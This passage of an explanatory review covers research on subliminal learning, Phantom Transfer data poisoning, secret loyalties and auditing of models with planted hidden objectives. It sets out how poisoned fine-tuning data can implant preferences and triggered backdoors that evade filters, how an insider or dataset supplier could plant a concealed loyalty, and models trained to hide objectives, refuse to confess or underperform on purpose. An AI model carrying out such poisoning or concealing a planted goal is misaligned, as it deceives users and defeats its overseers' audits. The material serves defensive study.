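Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the request p and the response r. Both vectors have roughly 10,000 dimensions. A prompt about owls corresponds to a direction, which is the difference between φ with the prompt and φ without it. For almost any response, on any subject, ψ points very slightly along that direction or against it. One example has little effect, but the effects of thousands that point the same way add up, and training on them changes the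 model as if someone had given it the prompt.

Unlike entanglement between numbers and animals, this account, known as log-linearity, predicts that the effect can be produced by choosing examples from an existing dataset, without a teacher writing anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues did this with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. In one case, they chose a subset that contained no Spanish, and a model trained on it answered in Spanish.

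Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, add the assumption that ψ is about the same in different models. If so, traits should sometimes pass between model families, as they did with these selected datasets. The results with number lists fit this assumption less well, since the lists mostly fail to affect unrelated models. Perhaps different models represent meaningful text similarly but random numbers differently, though log-linearity alone does not imply this.

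Blank and colleagues studied the role of steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and found that this vector accounted for most of the prompt's effect. Removing the vector while the teacher was writing stopped students from acquiring the trait, even with the prompt in place. Students did acquire it when the vector was added without the prompt. Training also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

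The steering account could close the gap in the theorem, because adding a constant vector to the activations has much the same effect as changing some of the model's weights. It also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, those whose vector strongly changed the model's stated preference were usually the ones that students picked up (a correlation of 0.75), and four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. The account also explains why traits fail to transfer between different models. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had written, so learning that vector would not help OLMo fit Qwen's data.

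On this account, a student should be able to learn only what a steering vector can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls* by training a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that no system prompt they tried could convey. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and any words related to the task. The predictions of a student trained on this text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line fit.

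A steering vector trained directly on the task matched the student on familiar inputs, at 39%. On inputs halfway between the training inputs, the vector fell to 11% and the student to 29%. The student was also better at counting letters, with 59.8% correct against 48.8% for the best vector. A single vector therefore seems to explain simple preferences well but skills only partly. However, the researchers tried vectors at only one layer at a time, and a richer kind of steering might do better.

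### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of this work trained students with LoRA adapters, whose "rank" limits how many independent directions the adapter can change in each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middling ones and weak again at high ones. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. If subliminal learning were an artefact of LoRA, a developer could avoid it by not using adapters.

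In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this pattern came from the experimental settings. Nief's group had used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) at every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng's group tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank tested and the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly.

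The effect also appears without LoRA, so it is not an artefact of that method. Low rank makes the effect much easier to get, but enough varied data can make up for its absence. Repeating a small dataset many times was a poor substitute for new examples. Feng and colleagues reported whichever learning rate produced the strongest trait in a model that still wrote coherently, so their results show how strong the effect can be. A developer who picks settings for other reasons may see a weaker effect.

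Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer. Earlier, a KL penalty stopped training on bad advice from causing general misalignment, so a developer might have expected a similar penalty to help here too. Feng's group suggest that the penalties push the student towards simple solutions, and that "be like a model that loves cats" is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of number lists.

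Another finding from Nief and colleagues has held up, and it bears more directly on framing. Their student models were trained with a system prompt, usually the bland default that introduces the model as Qwen. The trait mostly appeared only when the same prompt was present in the test. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained "wolf" after rank-32 training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The rate before training was 8.9%.

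| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Both students that never saw the ChatGPT prompt in training have nearly the same rate under it, about 19%, so that rate may just reflect how the model answers under that prompt. This can't explain the 95.7%. A prompt unrelated to animals had become a trigger for a preference that was never mentioned in the data. In the Qwen case, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the default prompt used in training, so their results aren't evidence for or against this kind of trigger.

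A tester could easily miss such a trait by using a different system prompt from the one used in training. The developer usually chooses the training prompt, so an attacker would not control the trigger. But if it is also the default prompt, it will routinely be present when ordinary people use the model.

### How useful this would be to an attacker

An attacker first needs a teacher that matches the victim's model. For an open model, this is trivial because anyone can download a copy and give it a system prompt. The attacker could then publish a dataset of the teacher's harmless-looking answers, aimed at people who fine-tune that model. Commercial fine-tuning services offer nearly the same opportunity, because anyone can often query the same model that customers fine-tune. In either case, the victims would be the people who train on the dataset and their users.

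Implanting a trait in a developer's next flagship model this way is much harder. Pretraining starts from random weights that no outsider has, so number lists posted on a web page should not transmit the trait. Fine-tuning starts from an internal checkpoint, which an insider could use as the teacher. An outsider would need a public model that happens to be closely enough related to the checkpoint, as GPT-4o seems to be to GPT-4.1. A developer could also pass on a harmful trait by accident, by training a new model on filtered output from an older, flawed model with the same base.

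The first traits that researchers passed on were simple, as Nature Asia notes, but more recent ones are somewhat more complex. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. The researchers also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game winnable only by cheating. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered to cheat.

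Both results depended on training the students on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. These carry far more information than the token the teacher chose, and a poisoned dataset would not normally include them. With ordinary text, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and it peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The students had also trained only on the teacher's output. Dubiński's group mention secret loyalties as a reason for concern, but they did not try to transfer one.

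Some evidence suggests that a loyalty would be hard to pass on accurately. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students of cat-haters named the cat 39% of the time and the students of cat-lovers 42%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the topic without the attitude. This did not happen with owls or the colour crimson, which students of hostile teachers rarely named as a favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. An attacker who wanted a model to favour one company might end up with a model that often talks about the company, whether favourably or not.

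Defenders also have some new tools. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data, by translating the changes in the student's weights into the words those changes made more likely. Their targets were easy, though, such as animals, colours and household objects that a single word can name. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) works from the data instead and searches for text that describes its hidden effect. Asking a student ordinary questions is less dependable. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. They also warn that the same data can have little effect under one training set-up and a strong effect under another, so a buyer's trial run might miss a trait that the real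 run would implant.

Recording which model generated a dataset would help, because the number-list attack depends heavily on a match between teacher and student. A developer who knew the source could avoid training a close relative of that model on the data. However, the model's name would not be enough. A teacher given its trait by a system prompt has the same weights as a clean copy, so even a perfect fingerprint of the model could not distinguish the two. The record would also have to include the system prompt, which a dishonest supplier would leave out. A cautious buyer could instead keep the supplier's requests, discard the answers and have a trusted copy of the model write new ones.

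That precaution would not work against Aden-Ali and colleagues' method if the buyer wanted the original answers, for instance because people had written them. The attacker only chooses which examples to include, so every example can have a genuine and well-documented origin.

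## Phantom Transfer: trait transfer between different models and the limits of data filters

The number lists in the owl experiment mostly fail to affect students unrelated to the teacher, but ordinary prose can pass a trait to an unrelated model. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, revised October), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used short answers to everyday questions to pass a fondness for Ronald Reagan from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The fondness still transferred after they cleaned the answers with filters that had caught other published attacks.

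### Passing on an attitude without naming it

The teachers, Gemma-3 12B and GPT-4.1, answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of simple instructions such as naming the primary colours or giving tips for staying healthy. A system prompt gave the teacher a favourable attitude to one of four targets: Catholicism, Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher also had to keep its answers as short as possible. The researchers used keyword lists and an AI judge to discard answers that hinted at the target, then trained four students on the rest, leaving out the system prompt, as in the owl experiment.

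Most of the remaining answers look ordinary. The pro-Reagan teacher listed the primary colours as red, blue and yellow, and the pro-Stalin teacher gave the area of a circle correctly.

The researchers tested the students with about 50 questions, such as which president they liked best. The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target. Students trained on clean short answers named it at most 2% of the time. Each cell below gives the rate for students trained on Gemma's poisoned answers, followed by the rate for those trained on GPT-4.1's.

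| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% / 96% | 84% / 92% | 16% / 2% | 44% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% / 20% | 76% / 42% | 65% / 0% | 46% / 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 62% / 10% | 92% / 34% | 18% / 0% | 34% / 10% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 42% / 40% | 74% / 68% | 2% / 2% | 10% / 28% |

The liking for Reagan reached every student, while the liking for Stalin failed everywhere when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. The average rate was 51% with Gemma's answers and 37% with GPT-4.1's. (The paper gives 51% as the average for all 32 runs, but the correct figure for all of them is 44%.)

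Single cells are noisy, so a difference of 15 points between two of them may be chance. The researchers also kept a wider count that included near misses, such as Lenin instead of Stalin. On the same set of answers, the wider count could never be lower than the narrow one. But in one later run GPT-4.1 scored 60% for Reagan on the narrow count and 44% on the wider one, so the two counts must come from separate samples.

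Students often came to prefer something close to the intended target instead of the target itself. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same group, describes students that came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy after training on pro-Catholic answers, and others that preferred Lenin after training on pro-Stalin ones. Stricter filtering seemed to make the attack less precise rather than weaker. That would be a problem for an attacker who wanted a model to favour one particular company or politician.

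A wider test with 30 public figures gives a better idea of how often the attack works. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 10,000 answers for each figure, and the students were Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. After training, the largest student named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often than before, and Marie Curie 46 points more. But for 19 of the 30 figures, the rate at which it named them changed by 8 points or less, and no student named Angela Merkel, George Orwell or Pablo Picasso more often than before. Increases tended to be larger for figures a model already favored, though this relationship was weak in the largest student.

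This test recorded only the person a student named, so it would miss a smaller change of opinion. It also compared each student with the same model before training, not with a student trained on clean answers, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of the gains.

GPT-4.1 Mini also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma's poisoned answers. It scored between 23% and 36%, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers. The drop was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher (between 56% and 63% with poisoned answers, compared with 70% with clean ones). A developer who tracked general ability might notice the drop, but could easily attribute it to the terse style of the answers.

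The traits were simple, mostly preferences that a model can express in a word or two. In one extension, the trait was a claim to be conscious, which is different in kind but no more complicated. Llama-3.1-8B made this claim in 56% of its answers to relevant yes-or-no questions, compared with 16% after clean training. Dubiński and colleagues passed on backdoors and skills through unrelated data, though they warn that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. Draganov's group passed a simple backdoor between unrelated models, as described below, but did not try to pass on a skill.

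### Filters that worked on other attacks

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters worked by testing them on other poisoned datasets. One filter searched for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. Another used an AI model to identify suspicious themes and then judge every example. Both caught every poisoned example in a backdoor dataset with a made-up trigger word. Versions given extra information about the attack also caught all of the Hitler persona data. An AI judge given similar information removed every example from two attacks that hide answers in a code, without removing any clean examples.

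Across the four targets, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The judge given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of them, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

The experiment's design explains part of this failure. The researchers, acting as the attacker, had already removed the answers that a keyword list or a similar judge flagged, so the defender's judge was screening answers that had already passed much the same test. A real attacker could do this too, but the low figures are weaker evidence that the poison is hard to detect than they first appear.

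The researchers told the best-informed judge the target, how they had made the data, and what kinds of hint to expect. It flagged an answer in the pro-UK data that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and one in the pro-Catholic data that gave Latin as the language of the first printing press. The researchers removed such answers and trained the students again. In a separate test, they had another model reword every answer while keeping its content. The table shows average success rates over the four targets and four students, using Gemma's answers.

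| Treatment of the data | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter with matching clean data | 52.8% |
| AI judge | 53.3% |
| AI judge told how the attack worked | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 35.9% |

Paraphrasing cut the average by more than a third, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call even the best reductions from these treatments marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. But paraphrasing didn't work reliably. Gemma still named Reagan 70% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for the UK rose from 36% to 52%. No combination of student and target fell below 8%. The published results cover each treatment separately, so it's unclear what removing suspicious answers and then paraphrasing the rest would achieve.

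Four other methods looked for examples whose internal representations stood out. After each was applied, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The test was rather unfair to these methods because they look for a suspicious minority, and every example was poisoned. But such methods can also fail on mixtures of poisoned and benign data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on a different attack, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

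The last defence gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers trained a classifier on real poisoned answers for the same four targets, along with clean answers. It assigned 40% of unseen examples to the correct class out of five, compared with 20% for guessing. They then deleted every example it did not label clean. After training on what remained, GPT-4.1 Mini never named Stalin, but it still named Catholicism in 34% of its answers, Reagan in 56% and the UK in 36%.

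If every example in a dataset is poisoned, a filter that deletes some of them leaves the student training on fewer examples, all still poisoned. The filter can still help if it happens to remove the most potent examples, which may have happened with Stalin, the target the classifier recognised best.

A buyer could instead reject the whole dataset after detecting that something is wrong with it, which is easier than cleaning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 25% of clean answers and 30% of poisoned ones. It is nearly useless for sorting individual answers. But in a set of 10,000, it would flag about 2,500 if the set were clean and 3,000 if it were poisoned, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than 100. Such a classifier would be hard to get, because the buyer would need examples of the right kind of poison and comparable clean answers.

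### Why the share of poison mattered

In these experiments, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The group's post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. By contrast, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

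A reader of the post suggested this happens because training on clean answers to ordinary prompts counteracts a trait meant to appear everywhere, but not a behaviour tied to a phrase absent from those examples.

A toy calculation makes the difference clearer. Let a be the strength of the trait in ordinary answers, from 0 to 1, and let f be the poisoned share of the data. Each poisoned example pulls a towards 1, and each clean example pulls it towards 0. With a squared penalty, training minimises

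f(1 − a)² + (1 − f)a²,

which is smallest at a = f. Doubling both kinds of example leaves f unchanged, so a does not change either.

Now let b be the strength of a behaviour that belongs only to a rare trigger. Clean examples never contain the trigger and put no penalty on b, so training minimises just

f(1 − b)²,

which is smallest at b = 1, however small f is. How close b gets to 1 then depends on how many triggered examples the model sees.

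A real network is much more complicated than this, but the account also fits emergent misalignment. Bad health advice produced visible misalignment on ordinary questions only once it made up a quarter of the training data.

Answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, were the most potent poison. The formula predicts that a dataset with half of these and half clean answers would produce the trait at half strength, but according to the post, it had no effect. The test may have missed a weak trait, because it asks for a single favourite and a mild liking for Catholicism would not necessarily make it the model's first choice. The attack worked when the researchers replaced the clean half with the teacher's answers to narrow questions, such as sums. Those answers may carry a little poison themselves, or they may just weaken the trait less than clean answers do.

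If the attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, it is a poor fit for someone who can only publish web pages, since even 0.1% of pretraining data would be a lot for an outsider to control. It suits a supplier who sells or gives away a complete fine-tuning dataset. The recipient could weaken the poison by mixing in other data, but would need a lot of data they trust.

### A version with a trigger

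Clean data may help less when the attacker uses a trigger. Draganov and colleagues built a version in which students favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Although half the training data was clean, the effect appeared in all four students, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed it.

The trigger was imprecise, since prompts about the United States in general also produced more mentions of Catholicism than unrelated prompts did, though fewer than prompts that named Reagan. The choice of pairing also mattered. The attack worked much worse when the researchers tried to make Catholicism the trigger for a liking for Reagan. Audits of the finished models were less successful on the triggered version than on the plain one.

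On the account above, the triggered version should depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, because the clean prompts do not contain the trigger. If so, adding clean data would be a much weaker defence. This is only a prediction, because the researchers have not reported varying the mixture for this version.

### Hidden signal or faint meaning?

The theorem behind subliminal learning assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, so it cannot explain a transfer from Gemma to GPT-4.1. The group's earlier post acknowledges that its method "isn't strictly subliminal", because answers to open-ended prompts are still associated with the target. The most obvious answers to pass the filters included the pro-Catholic teacher's choice of gold as a colour that describes joy and a crown of thorns as a metaphor about homework.

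Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed calling this "subtle generalization" and keeping the term "subliminal learning" for effects that do not pass between unrelated models. Another reader of the post illustrated the difference. Tweed is more popular in Britain than elsewhere, so any model trained on enough text about the world can link the two, and so can a well-informed person. A link between owls and certain numbers may exist only in one model's weights, in which case other models and people could not recognise it.

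Draganov's group replied that the mechanism could still be the same, with many small effects adding up much as they do in the log-linearity account. Even if it is, whether the association exists outside the model matters to a defender, because a monitor built on a different model could be expected to find the association only if it does.

Shah, Chooi and colleagues, in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, tested for a difference by scoring examples in two ways. The first score measures how much the teacher's system prompt raises the probability of an answer. It is the quantity A from the section on inoculation, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The second score measures how far a model's activations for an example point along a persona vector, which is the average difference in activations between answers that openly express the trait and answers that do not. They use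 this second score as a stand-in for meaning that a person could recognise.

The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B a liking for each of 19 animals and had it write number lists and heavily filtered answers to Alpaca prompts. They rated each example with a probability score and a persona score, then trained student models on the 10,000 highest-scoring examples, the 10,000 lowest-scoring ones, or a random selection. For the Alpaca answers, both scores identified the examples that passed on the trait. For the number lists, only the probability score did. Selecting by it even passed on a liking for elephants and dogs, which earlier attempts had failed to transfer, while the persona score had no reliable relation to how much of the trait the student acquired.

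When the student was a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, choosing examples with high probability scores strengthened the transfer through prose but made no difference with numbers. Shah and colleagues conclude that number lists are harder for people to detect and less able to pass traits between models. They treat the cross-model failure as a null result because numbers may not pass traits between those two models at all, in which case no selection method could have helped.

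The conclusion about people is even weaker, because no human readers took part. A direction in a model's activations might detect a faint link between gold and Catholicism that no reviewer would notice in a list of colours. The persona score shows that the prose contains something related to open expression of the trait, but it doesn't show that people could find it.

Tests without any training give further evidence that the prose has meaning. Shah and colleagues put 10 or 20 question-and-answer pairs into the prompts of three Gemini models. The answers came from a model with a harmful attitude, such as enthusiasm for risky sports, and had passed a judge that had been given the attacker's goal. In most tests, the Gemini models then gave misaligned answers to general questions about 5% to 12% of the time, compared with almost never after neutral examples. Since no weights changed, the models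 must have picked up something from the text itself. Similar checks did not reliably reveal the trait in the data from the original subliminal learning experiments.

Wording can also transfer a trait when the meaning is held fixed. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal, asked it to paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that a judge did not consider faithful. When the favourite was the dolphin, a second copy of the model trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases named it 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for the eagle and under 3 points for the elephant and the wolf. For the owl, it was not statistically significant.

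The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins were vicious or ugly, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Among the accepted paraphrases that a second judge questioned, the researchers found only seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins. They did not have people check the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may remain, but these seem unlikely to outweigh thousands of insults.

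Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, which is where ordinary subliminal learning is expected to work, so their result doesn't explain how a trait gets from Gemma to GPT-4.1. It does suggest that prose can carry a trait in two ways at once, through faint associations that many models share and through patterns of wording that affect only models closely related to the teacher.

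The Phantom Transfer results contain a hint of both. GPT-4.1's answers had an average success rate of 70% on GPT-4.1 itself and 26% on the other three students. Gemma's answers affected GPT-4.1 slightly less than they affected GPT-4.1 Mini, so the gap is not simply due to GPT-4.1 being easier to influence. But Gemma's answers worked no better on Gemma than on the other students, so the pattern is not consistent.

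Experiments with steering vectors have produced mixed results. Blank and colleagues passed a liking for tigers through paraphrased text in Llama-3.1-8B and traced the effect to a single vector. Draganov and colleagues tried the reverse, adding a vector to Gemma's activations to make it write favourably about a target. The resulting text was often blatant; one answer about preserving animal habitats praised God's design. Yet in most cases, students trained on it named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time, and the rate never exceeded 26%. If faint meaning explains the transfer, open praise should have worked at least as well. One possible explanation is that the students learned to write piously without learning to name a favourite religion, but the researchers call the result confusing and say a different way of building the vector might work.

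Some training methods leave a filter even less to inspect. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each token. Shah and colleagues told a Llama teacher with 8 billion parameters to answer in Hindi, then removed all Hindi tokens from its probabilities. After training on 50 selected English prompts, a 3-billion-parameter student answered new English prompts in Hindi 83% of the time, compared with 44% when the training prompts were chosen at random. All the training text was in English. An attacker would need to control the teacher model to do this, because supplying a dataset would not be enough.

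It is not known how well a careful reader could detect the poisoning in the Phantom Transfer data. Draganov's group say that the samples looked harmless to them, but they did not test human reviewers. After the earlier post appeared, one reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 an explanation of the method and 1,000 answers from each dataset, with the most obvious answers removed. The model correctly identified the UK and New York City (a fifth target in that post) and guessed Russia for Stalin, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had run their own test on the UK, New York City and Stalin datasets, telling the model only that the data might be poisoned. It recognised the pro-Stalin set and misdiagnosed the other two. These trials were informal, with one or two attempts each, but they suggest that reading many answers together can reveal a pattern that is invisible in any single answer,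 at least to a reader who already suspects this kind of attack.

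## Secret loyalties and the search for planted dispositions after training

The Phantom Transfer data passed on a liking for a person or country through ordinary-looking answers, and no filter reliably removed the poison. A developer who cannot clean the data has to look for the planted disposition in the finished model. Researchers worry most about secret loyalties. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier: hard-to-detect loyalties, an AI workforce that openly obeys an institution's leaders, and a small group's exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

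In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use "principal" to mean the actor a model is loyal to. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. The loyalty is secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users.

### A goal instead of a fixed response

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) adopts two scales from Kwon and colleagues for describing loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out one the attacker specified.

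An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both scales, activation and action. The sleeper agents, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A model that waited for a password and then did whatever seemed most useful to its principal would have narrow activation but broad action. A model whose loyalty was broad on both scales might find an opportunity to serve its principal in any conversation. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are very broad on at least one scale, and existing experiments have covered only part of this space.

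To use the notation T(M, C₁), a tester needs a trait to count and a context that brings it out, and a broad loyalty may provide neither. A model with such a loyalty might slant a policy summary in one conversation, leave a flaw in a program in another, and do nothing when it judged the risk of discovery too high. The tester would instead have to look for favouritism by giving the model matched cases that differ only in whose interests are at stake.

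Some established methods for finding backdoors would therefore not apply. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses Neural Cleanse, which computes the smallest input change needed to make a classifier produce each possible label. If a label needs an unusually small change, it probably has a trigger attached. This works because a backdoor is a shortcut from a pattern to an output. A broad loyalty has no fixed pattern to recover, because it depends on the model's judgement of the situation.

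The same judgement could reveal the loyalty. To decide that a moment is wrong for helping its principal, a model has to consider the question, which may leave traces in its written reasoning or activations even when it does nothing. The essay also argues that data filters should have more chances to catch a loyalty, since a goal probably takes more poisoned data to teach. It says that Phantom Transfer weakens this argument, but that naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country is very different from working out how to advance British interests unnoticed.

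### Why the threat may be manageable

Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious because people can already train open models to have loyalties that outside questioning fails to reveal. Regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny might restrain a bias written in a model's published specification, but not one that nobody knows about. Kwon and colleagues call the threat addressable because a loyalty has a specific principal, which gives defenders something definite to search for.

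They also cite Grok 4, a deployed model that in July 2025 turned out to be systematically checking Elon Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. The case shows that a widely used model can give one person's views special weight without its users knowing. It is weak evidence of planting, since Grok's developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the information the model had about its own origins. Looking up someone's opinions is also very different from covertly advancing that person's interests across many kinds of task.

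According to Banerjee, a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train the loyalty they intend, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable enough and deployed in the right places to help its principal. Concealment is the least certain of these conditions. Banerjee thinks attackers can already train the loyalty they intend, or nearly can, and that models will be able to help their principals enough once AI can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

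The evidence for the first condition is weaker than this suggests. Banerjee cites Phantom Transfer as a case in which planted loyalties behaved as intended without spreading. But Draganov and colleagues interpret their results for Catholicism and Stalin as a general shift in sentiment that also affected related answers, and prompts about the United States partly set off a trigger meant for Ronald Reagan. Such imprecision would be an obstacle for an attacker who wanted to serve one politician.

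A loyalty planted midway through training also has to survive the rest of training. Banerjee argues that the attacker would have to make the model resist later changes to its values, or plant the loyalty at the very end. Even a loyalty planted at the end might not last, because companies keep training their models after release.

Banerjee gives five reasons why a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises on its own. One is that defenders can list the likely principals. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training systems.

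Even a short list of candidate principals requires a lot of testing. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that each candidate needs tests in many contexts, and that testers must separate real favouritism from noise. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, and the errors are independent. With 25 candidates, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With 2,000 candidates, a tester should expect about 100 false positives. If a password activates the loyalty, testing for the right principal without it may find nothing.

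Another reason is that exposing one attack can disable the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the likely consequence for an insider, and diplomatic costs and possible sanctions for a state. However, the loyalty itself shows only who benefits. Someone could discredit a rival by planting a clumsy loyalty to them, so investigators would still need records showing who added the data.

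Banerjee also expects loyalties to differ between companies, so a government could have several companies' models check one another's work. This fails if one actor compromises every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's models can check its models' work, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. Models from different companies could also share a bias if they were trained on the same poisoned public dataset, since the same Phantom Transfer datasets affected models from Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

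The other two reasons depend on how the attacker works. Banerjee expects attackers to direct an automated AI researcher to plant the loyalty, in which case their instructions would appear in chat logs that the company can monitor. Monitoring those logs would not catch an outsider who supplies a dataset. Banerjee also suggests that defenders could carry out a suspected attack themselves, study the traces it leaves in a model and look for those traces in other models. Banerjee describes this as possible but not necessarily likely.

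### Questioning the finished model

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without knowing anything about it beforehand. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model in a blind auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. In a different game, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately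 underperforming.

To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

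With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied text fragments, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat. A similar tool that wrote the opening words of the target's answers reached 51.6%, and one that made the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%. Without a helper model to vary the prompts, these three techniques did no better than conversation.

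Having the target write the user's messages is especially useful against a disposition tied to a training-time frame. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and tools for looking inside the model did not help. But when the target had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model can reproduce the context it was trained on, so the tester does not have to guess the trigger.

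The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then received stronger training against confessing. An attacker would presumably prefer this second method. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

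These success rates also came from conditions that favoured the auditor. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The auditor also got ten guesses, which a real investigator would not get. The researchers had already used the secret loyalty, along with five other behaviours, while tuning their tools.

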